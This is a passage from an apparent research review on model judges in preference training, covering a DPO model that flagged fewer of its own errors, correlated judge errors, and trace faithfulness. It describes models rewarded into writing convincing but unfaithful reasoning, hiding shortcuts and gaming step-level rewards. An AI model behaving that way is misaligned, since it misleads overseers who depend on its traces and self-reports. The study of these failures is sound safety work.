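| Wrong answers flagged | 40 (67.8%) | 21 (44.7%) |
| Wrong answers not flagged | 19 | 26 |

The trained model made fewer mistakes but left more of them unflagged. It also became less likely to reject its right answers, so DPO seems to have made it more approving in general. Removing the mistakes that were easiest to notice would not fully explain the change. Even if the model used to flag all 12 of the eliminated errors, it would still have flagged 28 of the remaining 47, or 60%.

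Even the version of the model trained on "backward" pairs, which taught it to prefer correct verdicts on its own answers, flagged only 46.3% of its errors. The experiment used one small model, easy problems and few errors, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

The labels came from an answer key, so a judge's mistakes can't explain the result. But the result suggests a risk for self-rewarding training, where even a judge that starts out accurate could become more lenient as the policy improves.

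### Judges that share the policy's blind spots

A judge is least useful when it overlooks the same mistakes as the policy. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan et al., 2025) studied this with 37 models on nine sets of problems. It measured the gain from a judge as the accuracy of the solutions the judge accepted minus the accuracy of all solutions. If 60% of all solutions are right but 75% of the accepted ones are, the gain is 15 points.

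Gains were largest when the judge came from a different model family and smallest when a model checked its own work. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family. These results support choosing a judge from another family, although the models tested are now dated.

Even then, the judge may share many of the policy's blind spots. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 preference pairs. Each was 91% to 93% accurate, but they made the same mistakes together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors, ρ, was 0.56. The researchers convert this into an effective number of independent judges:

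n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

A developer who keeps only the pairs on which all three judges agree would therefore keep many of their shared mistakes. Adding weaker models makes the panel's errors more independent but can lower its accuracy. A majority vote of these three judges was right 93.3% of the time, against 91.5% for a panel of 11 that included five small open models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) similarly reports that its best single judge beat its whole panel.

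The problem may grow as models improve. Both *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar errors. But some of the overlap could come from mislabelled benchmark pairs, which make up a larger share of apparent errors as judges get better.

### Does rewarding good-looking traces make them less faithful?

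A trace is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. This matters for alignment because people and other models may read traces to learn what a model is doing and why. A judge normally sees only the text, so it can reward a convincing explanation that the model made up after recalling the answer. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (Lin, Zhang and Feng, 2026) describes this pattern.

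Rewarding tidy traces could make this worse. In the earlier example from Skywork-VL Reward, the trace that kept correcting itself scored far lower than the concise one. A policy trained on such scores might learn to make fewer false starts or only to leave them out of the trace, and the judge couldn't distinguish between the two.

Leaving the trace alone doesn't guarantee faithfulness either. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning can raise a model's reward while its traces omit the shortcuts it uses. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites evidence that models often settle on an answer early and then write further steps that don't contribute to it.

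The effect of training probably depends on which features of the trace earn reward. Rewarding only the final answer puts no direct pressure on the trace, and a length penalty puts pressure only on its length. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) found that pressure on length isn't always harmful. A judge that scores the reasoning puts pressure on its content. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models trained on step-by-step rewards can learn to write convincing steps that have no real connection to their answers.

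Training can also repair some of the damage. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that when models' traces had become less useful to a monitor (a model that reads traces to predict properties of the output), further training restored much of that usefulness. Most of this evidence doesn't come from DPO on judged pairs, so it shows that rewarding good-looking traces can make them less faithful, but not how often DPO does so.

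### Answer checkers and human mistakes

Answer checkers now drive much of the training that makes models good at reasoning. Judge accuracy therefore matters less in mathematics and programming, where a checker can override a judge's mistaken preference for a wrong answer. It matters more for tasks without a known answer, and for choosing between traces that both get the answer right.

Answer checkers also reward right answers reached by poor methods. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that this may teach models to guess an answer and check that it works instead of deriving it.

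People make mistakes too, so replacing them with a model judge needn't make the labels worse. In the experiment by Sun, Yeo and colleagues, both people and models missed many flaws in solutions with right answers. The human judges were members of the public recruited online. Experts would probably have done better, but at a much higher cost.

The main advantage of human labels may be their variety. Hundreds of annotators will have somewhat different blind spots, whereas a single judge model has the same blind spots on every pair. This advantage is limited because people also share some weaknesses, such as overlooking missing steps.

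### What a useful test of a judge would include

A useful test would start with pairs of traces written by the policy that the judge will help to train, including pairs in which both traces reach the right answer but only one has sound reasoning. Developers would repeat the test with new traces after each round of training. If the judge's accuracy fell from 85% to 75%, the policy would be moving towards traces that the judge ranks less accurately.

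Developers should also test how well the judge selects from many traces. They could have it choose the best of 16, then the best of 100, and check its choices against an answer key or expert opinion. In the earlier example, this would reveal a flaw that affected only 2% of random pairs. But training may produce traces that the starting policy would almost never write, so Tiwari and colleagues recommend training a policy against the judge before relying on it.

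Another model can help check the results, but the same tricks may fool it, as they fooled gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, so people should also read some of the highest-scoring traces. Hossain and colleagues also recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find mistakes that several judges share. For training, that set should include problems the policy often gets wrong, because shared mistakes would do the most harm there.

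Finally, developers should test the trained policy for side effects, such as flagging fewer of its own mistakes. This test needs more data than *Forward versus Backward* used. Developers would need about 360 wrong answers from the policy before training and another 360 afterwards to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 68% to 58% in the share of mistakes flagged.
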